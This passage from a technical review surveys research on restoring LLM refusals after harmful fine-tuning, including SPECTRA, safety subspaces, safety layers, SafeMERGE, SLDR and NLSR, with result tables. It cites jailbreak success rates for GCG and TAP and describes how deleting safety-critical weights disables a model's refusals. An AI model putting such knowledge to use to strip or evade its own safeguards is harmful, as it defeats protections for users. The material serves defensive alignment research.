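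Chhabra and colleagues tested models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table gives the ASR before and after the repair. GCG and TAP are automated jailbreaks, which search for wordings that get past a model's refusals.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain harmful requests | GCG | TAP | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
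| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The finance version of Gemma 2 is the clearest case of restoration. The other four models already refused nearly all the plain requests, so they had little safety to regain there. They improved mostly against jailbreaks and on requests from their own fields. The comparison leaves out the original chat models' scores on these attacks, so the repair may have made some models safer than the originals rather than only restoring what they had lost. The finance version of Llama 2 improved against TAP, but it barely improved on requests about finance and did not improve on two of the other attack tests.

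The repair did little harm to ordinary performance. Scores in the models' own fields rose or fell by at most about three points. The largest loss on a general benchmark was on BoolQ, where the finance version of Gemma fell from 91 to 86 percent. Results on a test of long conversations were erratic. One model's score for retaining instructions fell from 29 to 13 percent, while another's rose from 10 to 24 percent.

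On 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, the share of false refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points and by 0.2 on average. The average increase for five rival methods ranged from 7.5 to 94 points. This is better evidence than most restoration studies offer, but Alpaca consists mainly of obviously harmless requests. The worked example suggests that the risk is in harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which XSTest would cover.

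Chhabra and colleagues also tested which direction and which layer worked best, using the medical version of Llama 2 and a simpler edit without Π. Adding the original model's direction at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction was strongest reduced GCG's success rate from 31 to 4 percent. Adding it at the layer it came from reduced the rate only to 20 percent. The fine-tuned model's own direction did worse at both layers, with rates of 25 and 27 percent. A direction copied from the original model can therefore still work after fine-tuning, even when the best layer for adding it has changed.

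The full method reduced GCG to 6 percent on the same model, so the restriction to harmful-prompt directions didn't improve safety on this attack. It may still prevent false refusals. Comparing false refusals with and without Π would show whether the extra precision is useful.

In the fine-tuned model, the layer that SPECTRA edits wrote about a quarter less refusal signal than in the original model. Almost all of that loss came from earlier layers passing on a weaker signal, not from changes to the layer's own weights. SPECTRA therefore compensates for damage that happened elsewhere, so a successful edit in one place is poor evidence that safety was lost there.

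### How many directions a repair needs

SPECTRA's change to each matrix has rank one. The one-shot repair can also be used to study how small a target can be, and it is a different approach because it starts from training on a refusal and assumes nothing about an alignment subspace.

Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on a safety example and applied SVD to it. They then added up the squared strengths of the top k directions as a share of the total:

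| Directions kept | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

A matrix in these models can have several thousand directions, so 20 is a tiny fraction. The gradient from one general refusal also resembled the average gradient over all 256 safety examples. The overlap between their main directions was between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and the refusal. This helps explain why one example can repair a model nearly as well as hundreds.

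A short text always produces a gradient with few directions, whatever its subject, because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token. The analysis doesn't include gradients from other texts of similar length, such as math problems or recipes, so it shows that a safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions but not that it is more concentrated than other gradients.

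The edit itself is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues kept only the top k pieces of the gradient and subtracted them from the damaged weights:

W′ = W − αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ)

Here η is the learning rate and α is the strength of the correction. They report that just 20 directions are enough to restore safety to its level before the harmful fine-tuning, although their appendix describes the refusal rate as nearly matching the original at 50, which is still a small number.

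The strength, α, also mattered. On Llama 2, ASR stayed fairly high when α was below about 0.8, and the over-refusal mentioned earlier began above 1.2. The step size still had to be tuned when the number of directions was limited. Limiting them also didn't improve on the ordinary one-shot repair, which had already restored safety with almost no loss on the tasks.

### Are the directions specific to safety?

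Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) present the most thorough challenge to the whole approach in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They tested five models with 1 to 7 billion weights (two Llamas and three versions of Qwen2.5). For each, they built an alignment subspace from the difference between the base and chat models. They also trained base models on safe answers alone and built a second kind of subspace from that change, to isolate safety from general helpfulness.

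The two projection experiments each had two controls. One used k directions picked at random from the SVD of the same weight difference, and the other used directions from a random matrix. If the top directions were special, they should behave differently from both controls.

#### Keeping the part inside the subspace

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each chat model on 20,000 math problems and another on 4,000 harmful examples. They projected each update onto the subspace, discarded the rest, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K math problems and harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of the replies to those requests from 1 to 5.

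The share of energy kept grew in proportion to the number of directions. It was about the same for fine-tuning on math as on harmful data, and about the same for the alignment subspace as for random ones. Judged by size alone, neither kind of fine-tuning was concentrated in the alignment directions.

The effect on behavior did differ. These are the results for Llama 2 7B with half of all directions kept:

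| Part of the update kept | Math accuracy after math training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 20% | 1.74 |
| Top half of the alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random half of the same directions | 25% | 2.09 |
| Half the directions of a random matrix | 25% | 2.15 |
| The whole update | 30% | 3.41 |

The top alignment directions made the harmful update more harmful and the math update slightly more useful than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, good or bad. This casts some doubt on Safe LoRA and *AsFT*, which both treat movement along the alignment direction as relatively safe.

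The two effects differ in size, however. In Llama 2, the top half preserved 52 percent of the increase in harmfulness, against 21 to 25 percent for the random halves. It preserved 60 percent of the gain in math, against 50 percent for the random halves. The smaller Qwen models show a similar gap. The scales aren't really comparable, and the math differences are close to rounding error, but a modest link between these directions and safety is still possible.

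#### Removing the part inside the subspace

The second experiment was closer to a real repair. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on math data mixed with harmful examples, which made up 20 percent of the total. Then they removed the part of the update that lay along the top alignment directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, this should have reduced harmfulness while preserving math performance.

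Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random ones but hurt math accuracy more, so using the alignment subspace to choose what to delete was worse than choosing at random.

Two checks on the smaller Qwen models make this result more convincing. MMLU scores stayed within about a point under every projection, so the models weren't becoming less harmful by losing general ability. They also refused only 3 to 6 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest throughout, which rules out over-refusal as the explanation. Projecting ten layers of the smallest Qwen model one at a time didn't separate safety from math either.

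#### Comparing the subspaces

Perhaps the right subspace exists but the SVD of the alignment update doesn't reveal it. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different updates. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the main directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, their overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap equals 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. If each subspace has a single direction, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so the update and the subspace in the earlier example overlap by 0.8. Random subspaces of d-dimensional space overlap by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average.

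Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions. Opposite directions span the same line, so if there were a shared safety subspace, the two updates should overlap heavily. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the math and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any model.

The math and harmful updates could look alike just because both started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer training run.

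Part of this problem doesn't arise in the models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained for safety themselves, where the safety update overlapped most with the math update and much less with the harmful one. But that training didn't work very well. The safety-trained Llama 2 still averaged 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat model. A subspace built from such a weak safety update may reveal little about where effective safety training changes the weights. The researchers repeated the weight experiments on a small Llama trained with DPO and found the same patterns.

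Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in the models' activations. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from math problems. This result is compatible with a refusal direction like the one in SPECTRA. They accept that a single direction can control refusals in a particular model, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety and nothing else.

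### How a shared direction can still support a repair

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because a repair can be small without being specific to safety. A few directions can be enough to restore refusals even if they also affect math, grammar and everything else.

A repair can restore refusal and preserve math ability even if its direction in the weights isn't specific to safety. As a toy example, suppose a damaged model refuses a harmful request when a score R is above zero, and solves a math problem when a score T is above zero. It starts with R = −1 and T = 2, and each step along some direction raises R by 2 and lowers T by 1. After one step both scores are 1, so the model refuses the request and still solves the problem. After three steps R is 5 but T is −1, so it no longer solves the problem. One step works because R needed only a small increase and T could fall by 1 and stay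 above zero.

This is roughly the pattern in the one-shot study, where a rank-20 edit restored safety at one strength but hurt task performance at a somewhat higher one. It also explains why projection did badly in the experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues. Projection removes parts of the fine-tuning update, including the parts that improved math, whereas the rank-20 edit keeps the whole update and adds a small correction.

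A correction doesn't have to reverse the original damage. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) found that in models with deliberately weakened refusals, ordinary fine-tuning could restore much of the refusal while reversing only 0.4 percent of the original weight edit on average. SPECTRA likewise compensates for a loss in earlier layers by boosting a later one. There seem to be many ways to restore refusal, which makes repair easier but also makes a successful repair weaker evidence of where safety is stored.

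Two findings still conflict, though the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to harmful gradients, which should produce a high overlap between the two. Ponkshe and colleagues found no special overlap between safety and harmful updates. A gradient describes the best next step from one point in the weights, while an update is the sum of hundreds or thousands of steps, most of which may concern style, format and general skill.

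Ponkshe and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion more broadly than their tests allow, for example when they write that no selective removal is possible. Their method covers only linear subspaces, so it could miss a curved or otherwise nonlinear safety region. They also took their directions from the largest components of whole training runs. Safety might depend on weaker components, or on directions found by other means, such as the gradient of a refusal, the outputs on harmful prompts (which SPECTRA uses), or the curvature of the loss. Their largest models had 7 billion weights, and the pattern may differ in larger ones.

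Their controls would be easy to apply to the repairs that do work. Nobody has compared the rank-20 safety edit with an edit of the same size and rank taken from unrelated text, or replaced SPECTRA's harmful-prompt directions with random ones and counted the false refusals. If these controls worked nearly as well, the choice of subspace would matter little. If they worked much worse, that would be the first good evidence that targeting particular directions makes a repair more reliable.

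## Repairing selected layers

A model runs its layers in a fixed order, so safety could depend mainly on one group of consecutive layers. If so, a developer could repair only those layers of the fine-tuned model. Models start to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in their middle layers, but the evidence that those are the best layers to repair is much weaker.

### Locating a block of safety layers

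The best-known location method comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). It looks for a few consecutive layers in the middle of the model, first by comparing angles and then by scaling weights.

For the angle comparison, the researchers ran 100 harmful and 100 ordinary questions through a model and recorded the internal state at the last token after every layer. They paired questions at random and measured the angle between the two states in each pair. At each layer, they then computed

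gap = average angle(ordinary, harmful) − average angle(ordinary, ordinary)

Suppose that at layer 4 mixed and ordinary pairs both have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so the gap between their angles is zero. If the similarities at layer 12 are 0.7 for mixed pairs and 0.9 for ordinary ones, the angles are about 46 and 26 degrees, a gap of about 20. In real models the gap stays near zero for the first few layers, widens quickly in the middle and then levels off. The layers where it widens are a rough estimate of the safety layers.

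The scaling step is meant to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers. It uses 731 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers multiplied all the weights in a candidate block of layers by a constant and counted how many of these questions the model refused. They assumed that strengthening the safety layers makes a model more cautious. With a constant above 1, refusals should therefore rise as the block grows to include more safety layers, then fall once it includes layers unrelated to safety, which dilute the effect. The boundary is where refusals peak, or where they are lowest if the constant is below 1.

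Over-refusal is a questionable proxy for safety. A layer might make the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts containing the word "kill" without helping it refuse real requests for violence.

The method's original purpose was protection, by freezing these layers during later fine-tuning.

### Only half of the method replicated

Li and colleagues repeated both steps on the four models from the original study: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini. The angle comparison replicated well, with the gap widening at nearly the same layers for the original harmful questions and for each of nine new sets from a public safety dataset.

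The scaling step did not replicate. The original code for recognizing refusals wasn't available, so Li and colleagues tried both keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with one researcher's labels on a sample of 100 questions, but neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 or the size of the effect in Llama 3. In Phi-3, the lowest refusal count seemed to come at the last layer instead of the published boundary.

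They then replaced the 731 questions with two new sets of the same size from OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark. Across the datasets, the peaks for Llama 2 fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and those for Llama 3 at 13, 16 and 28. Each new set gave Llama 2 several peaks, which is hard to reconcile with a single block of layers. Gemma's curve on the original questions was too smooth to show a boundary, and Phi-3 had no clear minimum on the new ones.

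The missing code could explain the mismatch with the published counts, but not why the three datasets disagreed, because GPT-4 judged all of them. Li and colleagues fixed the lower boundary at its published estimate and searched only for the upper one, so the lower boundary remains untested.

A later study suggests one reason for the multiple peaks. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, scaled the layers of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, by 10 or 20 percent in each direction, and scored each layer by

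(refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / size of the change

For example, if the model refuses 60 times with a layer strengthened by 20 percent and 20 times with it weakened by 20 percent, the layer scores (60 − 20) / 0.2 = 200. Layer 13 scored +200, but neighboring layer 12 scored −185, which means that strengthening it made the model refuse less. A block containing both layers would mix opposite effects. These scores are rough because the study counted any answer containing "sorry", "cannot" or "it's important to" as a refusal, and many helpful answers contain those words.

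Other methods rank the layers differently. The five layers with the largest absolute scores in *SLDR* were 8, 10, 12, 13 and 15. *Panacea* (2025) describes a restoration method that adds a weight change designed to increase the loss on harmful text. Ranking layers by the size of that change gives 8, 9, 11, 12 and 17. Ranking by the size of the gradients from harmful data gives 0, 1, 16, 18 and 19, and a measure based on attention patterns gives the first five layers. The top ten layers in *SLDR* share four layers with the top ten by weight change, four with the top ten by gradient size and two with the top ten by attention patterns. Two random sets of ten from 32 layers would share about three on average.

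Studies agree more on the broad range of layers that matter for safety. *Panacea* found that the early and middle layers of Llama 2 contribute most, and most of the earlier work it reviews reached similar conclusions. But that range could include half the model, so it doesn't help much in choosing a few layers to edit.

### Merging safety into drifted layers

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) restores safety without needing a contiguous block of layers. It decides where to act with the same test as Safe LoRA, treating a matrix as having drifted from safe behavior if the cosine similarity between the matrix's update and that update's projection is below a threshold.

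Where Safe LoRA nearly deletes a drifted update, SafeMERGE blends it with a second one:

ΔW_merged = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

Djuhera and colleagues got ΔW_safe by training a separate copy of the original model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. They trained copies on between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest one, which they could reuse for every task. With α at 0.7 or 0.8, a drifted matrix keeps most of its fine-tuning update.

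In this study, a "layer" is a single attention matrix, since the fine-tuning changed only the query and value matrices. Each Llama model has 64 of these matrices and each Qwen model has 56. The recommended settings merged 28 in Llama 2, 29 in Llama 3.1 and 34 in each Qwen model. That is between 44 and 61 percent of the total, so the edit is selective but not narrow.

The table shows the results after fine-tuning on math problems. Each cell lists the share of unsafe replies on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

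| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% / 22.7% | 27.8% / 27.4% | 7.5% / 24.9% | 10.2% / 26.2% | 7.5% / 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% / 73.8% | 28.3% / 78.2% | 11.9% / 74.2% | 15.1% / 77.9% | 8.8% / 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% / 58.4% | 25.3% / 70.1% | 18.8% / 60.7% | 22.3% / 74.4% | 8.2% / 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% / 54.6% | 22.1% / 77.0% | 18.3% / 56.3% | 19.4% / 78.1% | 10.1% / 78.4% |

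RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the whole model, removed much of what the models had learned about math. After training on biomedical questions, Llama 2 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies with RESTA than with SafeMERGE (5.8 percent compared with 8.1), but its accuracy was 57.1 percent compared with 72.2. Safe LoRA preserved task performance well but restored less safety. SafeInstruct, a protection method that mixes 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data, came closest to SafeMERGE. It matched SafeMERGE's 7.5 percent rate of unsafe replies on Llama 2 after math training, and its task scores were at most 1.1 points lower.

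These results are good, but they are weak evidence about location. SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA use the same test to choose matrices, so the difference in their results probably comes mainly from what SafeMERGE puts into those matrices. The safe copies gave unsafe replies to about 1 to 7 percent of the DirectHarm requests, fewer than the original models did. Merging them in therefore adds new safety training, which partly strengthens safety as well as restoring it. Three of the four repaired models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning.

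Raising the threshold merges more matrices, which improves safety and lowers task accuracy. Merging as few as eight reduced harmful replies substantially. A developer could make a similar trade-off by merging every matrix and adjusting α, so the useful comparison would be with 28 randomly chosen matrices, which Djuhera and colleagues didn't try.

They did try choosing matrices by how far the weights had moved, ignoring direction. With this rule, Llama 3.1 gave 17.4 percent unsafe replies and solved only 42.1 percent of the math problems. Something other than the choice of matrices may have gone wrong, so this result may overstate the cosine test's advantage. The original model solved 73.8 percent before any math training, and blending two working updates shouldn't do that much damage.

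The study also doesn't test for over-refusal. MMLU scores barely changed, but Llama 2's were always below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they can't be used to judge whether the repair harmed that model's general capabilities.

### Retraining two layers

*SLDR* is a much narrower restoration method. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues train LoRA matrices on only two layers, those with the highest and lowest scores in their scaling test, using 100 harmful requests with safe responses. They turn the repair on only for suspicious prompts, which they identify by comparing the model's internal state at the highest-scoring layer with its states for known harmful and harmless prompts.

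The models were damaged by training them on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from a sentiment classification task. The table compares the share of unsafe replies after repairing selected layers with the share after the one-shot repair, which retrains the whole model on a single refusal.

| Model | Damaged | One-shot repair | Two-layer repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
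| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4% | 15.1% | 0.1% |

The two-layer repair left classification accuracy within about 0.1 points of the damaged model's, while the one-shot repair lowered it by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Most studies lack such a direct comparison with whole-model repair. The two-layer repair did clearly better, but it also used 100 times as many safety examples and a detector for harmful prompts.

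The choice of layers contributed little to the improvement. Retraining other layers instead left 0.2 percent of replies unsafe in Mistral and 0.9 percent in Qwen2.5, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 percent for the chosen pair. The difference in Qwen2.5 might be real, but retraining other layers still produced nearly all of the improvement.

Limiting the repair to two layers, about a sixteenth of the model, also did not protect utility by itself. With the repair switched on for every prompt, Llama 3.1 classified news articles with 72.7 percent accuracy, almost 12 points below the 84.3 percent it reached when the detector controlled the repair. In a similar experiment, the one-shot repair of the whole model lowered accuracy on the same task by 7 points.

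Much of the preserved utility therefore comes from the detector. A developer with a good detector could skip the repair and return a standard refusal whenever it fires. It's also unclear how well the system handles unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, unsafe replies fell only from 66.8 to 61.5 percent.

### Recognizing harm and restoring refusals

A layer can represent harmful and harmless requests differently without being the best place to repair refusals. The detector in *SLDR* relies only on this difference in representation. So does *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which uses representations from safety-sensitive layers to find and remove training examples likely to weaken safety. Neither requires editing the layers whose representations it uses.

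The angle comparison is good evidence for a difference in representation, but it doesn't show where refusal is determined, because later layers carry forward what earlier layers computed. Nor does it show what fine-tuning damaged. If the failure occurs in the last layers, as Guo and colleagues suggest, the middle layers may need no repair. SPECTRA's refusal direction also worked better at a layer other than the one it came from.

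When Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their projection tests one layer at a time, none of the ten layers they tried separated safety from math. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping activations at every layer of the same model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. This can be consistent with the angle comparison, because two groups of activations can have similar main directions and still be distinguishable. Suppose the states for harmful prompts lie near (10, 1) and those for harmless prompts near (10, −1). The main directions of the two groups differ by 11 degrees, so their overlap is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the groups can still be separated perfectly by the second coordinate.

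The single-layer tests are evidence against any layer handling only safety. They are weaker evidence against layer repair, because Ponkshe and colleagues only removed parts of a fine-tuning update and left the updates in all other layers in place. SafeMERGE and *SLDR* instead add new safety training, which can restore refusals even in layers also used for math.

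## Repairing selected neurons and individual weights

Most of the weights in even a single layer probably have little to do with refusing, so some methods score neurons or individual weights by how much they matter for refusals and edit only those with high scores. NLSR, the main restoration method of this kind, cut harmful replies by more than half while barely reducing performance on the fine-tuned tasks. However, more than half of the safety improvement seems to come from the replacement weights, which are taken from a model with exaggerated safety training.

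### How the scores work

Two of the scores, SNIP and Wanda, come from research on compressing models by deleting the weights that matter least. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used them instead to find the weights that matter most for refusing. They collected Llama 2's own refusals of harmful requests and scored every weight on that data. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, which is a smaller unit than a neuron in the usual sense.

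SNIP estimates how much the loss on the refusals would change if a weight w became zero:

SNIP(w) = |w × ∂L/∂w|

The second factor is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. The estimate is approximate because it treats the loss as a linear function of the weight.

Wanda ignores the loss and estimates how much the output of the weight's own matrix would change:

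Wanda(w) = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the overall size of the inputs that the weight multiplies. The two scores can rank weights differently. Suppose one weight is 0.5, with inputs of size 4 and a gradient of 0.01, and another is 0.1, with inputs of size 1 and a gradient of 0.3. Wanda scores the first much higher (2 versus 0.1), while SNIP scores the second higher (0.03 versus 0.005). This happens when a weight strongly affects its matrix's output but the rest of the model makes little use of that output.

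Wei and colleagues ranked each weight only against others in the same row of its matrix and selected the same percentage from every row. Before any further filtering, this method labels some weights in every row of every matrix as "safety weights", regardless of which weights safety actually depends on.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared two models instead, one from before safety training and one from after it. Their neurons are MLP neurons. Both models read the same text, and each neuron's score is the typical difference between its activations in the two:

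change score = √(average of (a_after − a_before)²)

If safety training changes a neuron's activations on two tokens from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.2, the differences are 0.4 and −0.3, and the score is about 0.35. A high score means only that safety training changed the neuron's activations. Chen and colleagues looked up which words the top neurons in Llama 2 promote and found groups such as food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but none related to safety.

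A fourth score measures what happens when a neuron is missing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, treat each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, set it to zero, and measure how far the layer's output moves:

importance = ‖h_without − h‖

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance reaches a threshold ε on every harmful request in a collection. If ε is 1, a neuron that scores 3 on 99 requests and 0.9 on the hundredth doesn't qualify. Adding requests can shrink the set of safety neurons but not enlarge it. In these experiments, the set accounted for less than 1 percent of the model's parameters.

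### Subtracting the weights that ordinary tasks need

A weight can score highly on refusals because the model needs it for every sentence it writes. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the weights a second time, on ordinary instructions and answers, and removing the top scorers on that list from the safety list. A toy model with six weights shows the effect:

| Weight | Safety score | Utility score |
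|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 7 |
| F | 1 | 3 |

If the top three weights for safety are A, B and C, and the top three for utility are C, A and E, subtracting the second list from the first leaves only B. A drops out, although it is the top safety weight, because it is also on the utility list. Adding a fourth weight, D, to the safety list changes the result to B and D. If the utility list has only one place, A stays in, although it ranks second for utility. The selected set thus depends heavily on the two cutoffs, and Wei and colleagues searched a wide range of values for both.

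They tested each selection by deleting its weights. Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed Llama 2's refusals, but also lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 58 to about 35 percent. With subtraction, they found a set of less than 3 percent of the weights whose deletion had much the same effect on refusals but left accuracy above 50 percent. Subtraction therefore separates refusal from general ability better than a safety score alone, though not completely.

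The deletion test shows that refusals depend on these weights in an intact model, but editing them may not repair a damaged one, since the damage may be elsewhere. Freezing them during fine-tuning gave little protection.

### Copying activations from a safer model

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing a repair. They took models that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet had their main safety training, and replaced the activations of about 20,000 neurons with those from the safety-trained version. For each new token, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and copied the chosen neurons' activations into the other model, which then produced the token.

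This method changes activations rather than weights, so it doesn't produce a repaired model, and it works only while the safety-trained model runs alongside. It also isn't quite restoration, because the models had not previously lost the safety they gained.

The 20,000 neurons made up 5.7 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. Chen and colleagues report that patching them recovered over 90 percent of the safety-trained model's safety. They measured safety with a model that scores each reply, where lower is safer. Patching lowered Llama 2's average score from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the safety-trained version, which recovered the whole gain from safety training. In Mistral, it recovered 97 percent of the gain. Gemma's score fell from −8.2 to −12.6, compared with −13.6 for the safety-trained version, which is 93 percent of the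 final score but only 81 percent of the gain. On the harder HarmBench requests, patching recovered between 71 and 82 percent across the three models.

As a control, Chen and colleagues also patched randomly chosen neurons, using the same number in each layer as in the safety set, and found no effect on safety. Sets of 20,000 neurons also quickly became less effective further down the ranking. So within a layer, it matters a great deal which neurons receive the new activations.

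Safety training in these models used IA3, which only rescales internal signals, and applied it only to the MLP layers, so it could not have changed the attention weights or any individual MLP weight. The result shows that a small part of the changes available to this training produced most of the effect, but ordinary safety training can change every weight and may spread its effects more widely.

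Chen and colleagues also trained one version of each model for safety and another for helpfulness, and found that about 15,000 of the 20,000 neurons on the safety list were also on the helpfulness list. Subtracting the helpfulness list would therefore have discarded most of the safety neurons. When they copied the helpful version's activations into the safe version at the shared neurons, helpfulness rose and safety fell in all three models. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. If safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons, no choice of neurons, however precise, can avoid the trade-off.

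### NLSR: transplanting weights from an amplified reference

*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) edits the weights directly after fine-tuning. The name stands for neuron-level safety realignment, but its units are single entries in the LoRA matrices.

The method starts by building a reference model that is safer than the original. It needs two sets of LoRA weights from the original safety training: W₀, from supervised fine-tuning on harmless answers, and W_a, from the preference training that followed. It continues along the line from the first to the second:

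W_ref = W_a + β(W_a − W₀)

Yi and colleagues set β to 0.9, so a weight that rose from 0.2 to 0.3 during preference training becomes 0.39 in the reference. This reference refused nearly all harmful requests.

Next, the method selects weights in the reference. It runs safety data through each matrix, uses SVD to find the main directions of the output, projects the matrix onto those directions, and keeps the largest 20 percent of entries in the projected matrix. It doesn't exclude the entries that ordinary tasks need.

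The third step uses cosine similarity to compare the selected weights in the reference with the same weights in the damaged model, layer by layer. Suppose a layer has two selected weights, 0.8 and 0.6 in the reference. If fine-tuning changed them to 0.7 and 0.7, the similarity is 0.99 and the layer probably needs no repair. If it changed them to 0.6 and −0.8, the similarity is zero. Layers with low similarity are more likely to get a transplant, which copies the reference's values into the selected positions and leaves the layer's other weights unchanged.

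The choice of layers is partly random. The probability of skipping a layer is a base value, which Yi and colleagues set at 0.5, plus an amount that grows with the layer's similarity rank. Even the most altered layer therefore has about a 50% chance of not being repaired.

They tested NLSR on a Llama 3 8B model that they had aligned with 2,000 preference pairs and then damaged by fine-tuning it on 1,000 task examples, 5 percent of them harmful. Each cell below gives the share of unsafe replies, then accuracy on the task.

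| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 56.6% / 94.8% | 55.7% / 88.8% | 53.2% / 51.0% |
| VLGuard (protection) | 53.2% / 95.1% | 50.7% / 88.4% | 51.0% / 48.6% |
| Lisa (protection) | 45.0% / 63.3% | 40.7% / 60.2% | 40.7% / 11.6% |
| Safe LoRA (restoration) | 52.1% / 94.0% | 48.5% / 75.7% | 45.0% / 27.2% |
| NLSR (restoration) | 20.4% / 95.2% | 19.7% / 87.8% | 15.4% / 55.6% |

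NLSR leads by a wide margin and took just over three minutes to find the weights. It also reduced unsafe replies from 53.1 to 18.4 percent in Mistral 7B, but only from 56.3 to 36.4 percent in Qwen2 7B. When 10 percent of the training data was harmful, it reduced Llama 3's unsafe replies to the separate HarmBench requests from 76.1 to 23.3 percent.

The comparison with Safe LoRA may be unfair. Safe LoRA nearly halved the math score here, but it hardly lowered math accuracy in the four models that Djuhera and colleagues tested. The similarity threshold of 0.6 may have been a poor setting for this model.

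Most of NLSR's advantage also seems to come from the amplified weights it transplants. Yi and colleagues tried the method without amplification, using the ordinary aligned weights as the reference. After training on news topics, the damaged model gave unsafe replies 55.7 percent of the time. Repair lowered this to 44.4 percent without amplification and 29.9 percent with it. After math training, the corresponding figures were 53.2, 41.5 and 25.1 percent. In both cases, restoring the original weights alone achieved less than half of the improvement. These results suggest that amplification accounts for a large part of the repair, but they are only a rough guide, because the full method did considerably better in the main results with what look like the same settings.

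How well NLSR works also depends on how the original model learned to refuse. When Yi and colleagues aligned the model with supervised fine-tuning alone, NLSR lowered unsafe replies only from 53.3 to 46.6 percent. After each of four kinds of preference training, it lowered them to between 17.0 and 31.9 percent.

The choice of weights affected how much safety was restored. Transplanting randomly selected weights reduced unsafe replies from 56.6 to 46.1 percent. Transplanting weights selected by Wanda or SNIP reduced them to about 30 percent, and NLSR's own selection reduced them to 20.4 percent. Task accuracy was at least 95.8 percent in every case, so random selection harmed the task no more than careful selection did.

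The choice of layers seems to matter much less. Yi and colleagues diagnosed the damage in a model fine-tuned on sentiment and used that diagnosis to repair one fine-tuned on news topics. The repaired model gave 19.2 percent unsafe replies, compared with 19.7 percent when the diagnosis came from the news model itself. Either fine-tuning damages similar layers whatever the task, or comparing the layers adds little to the repair.

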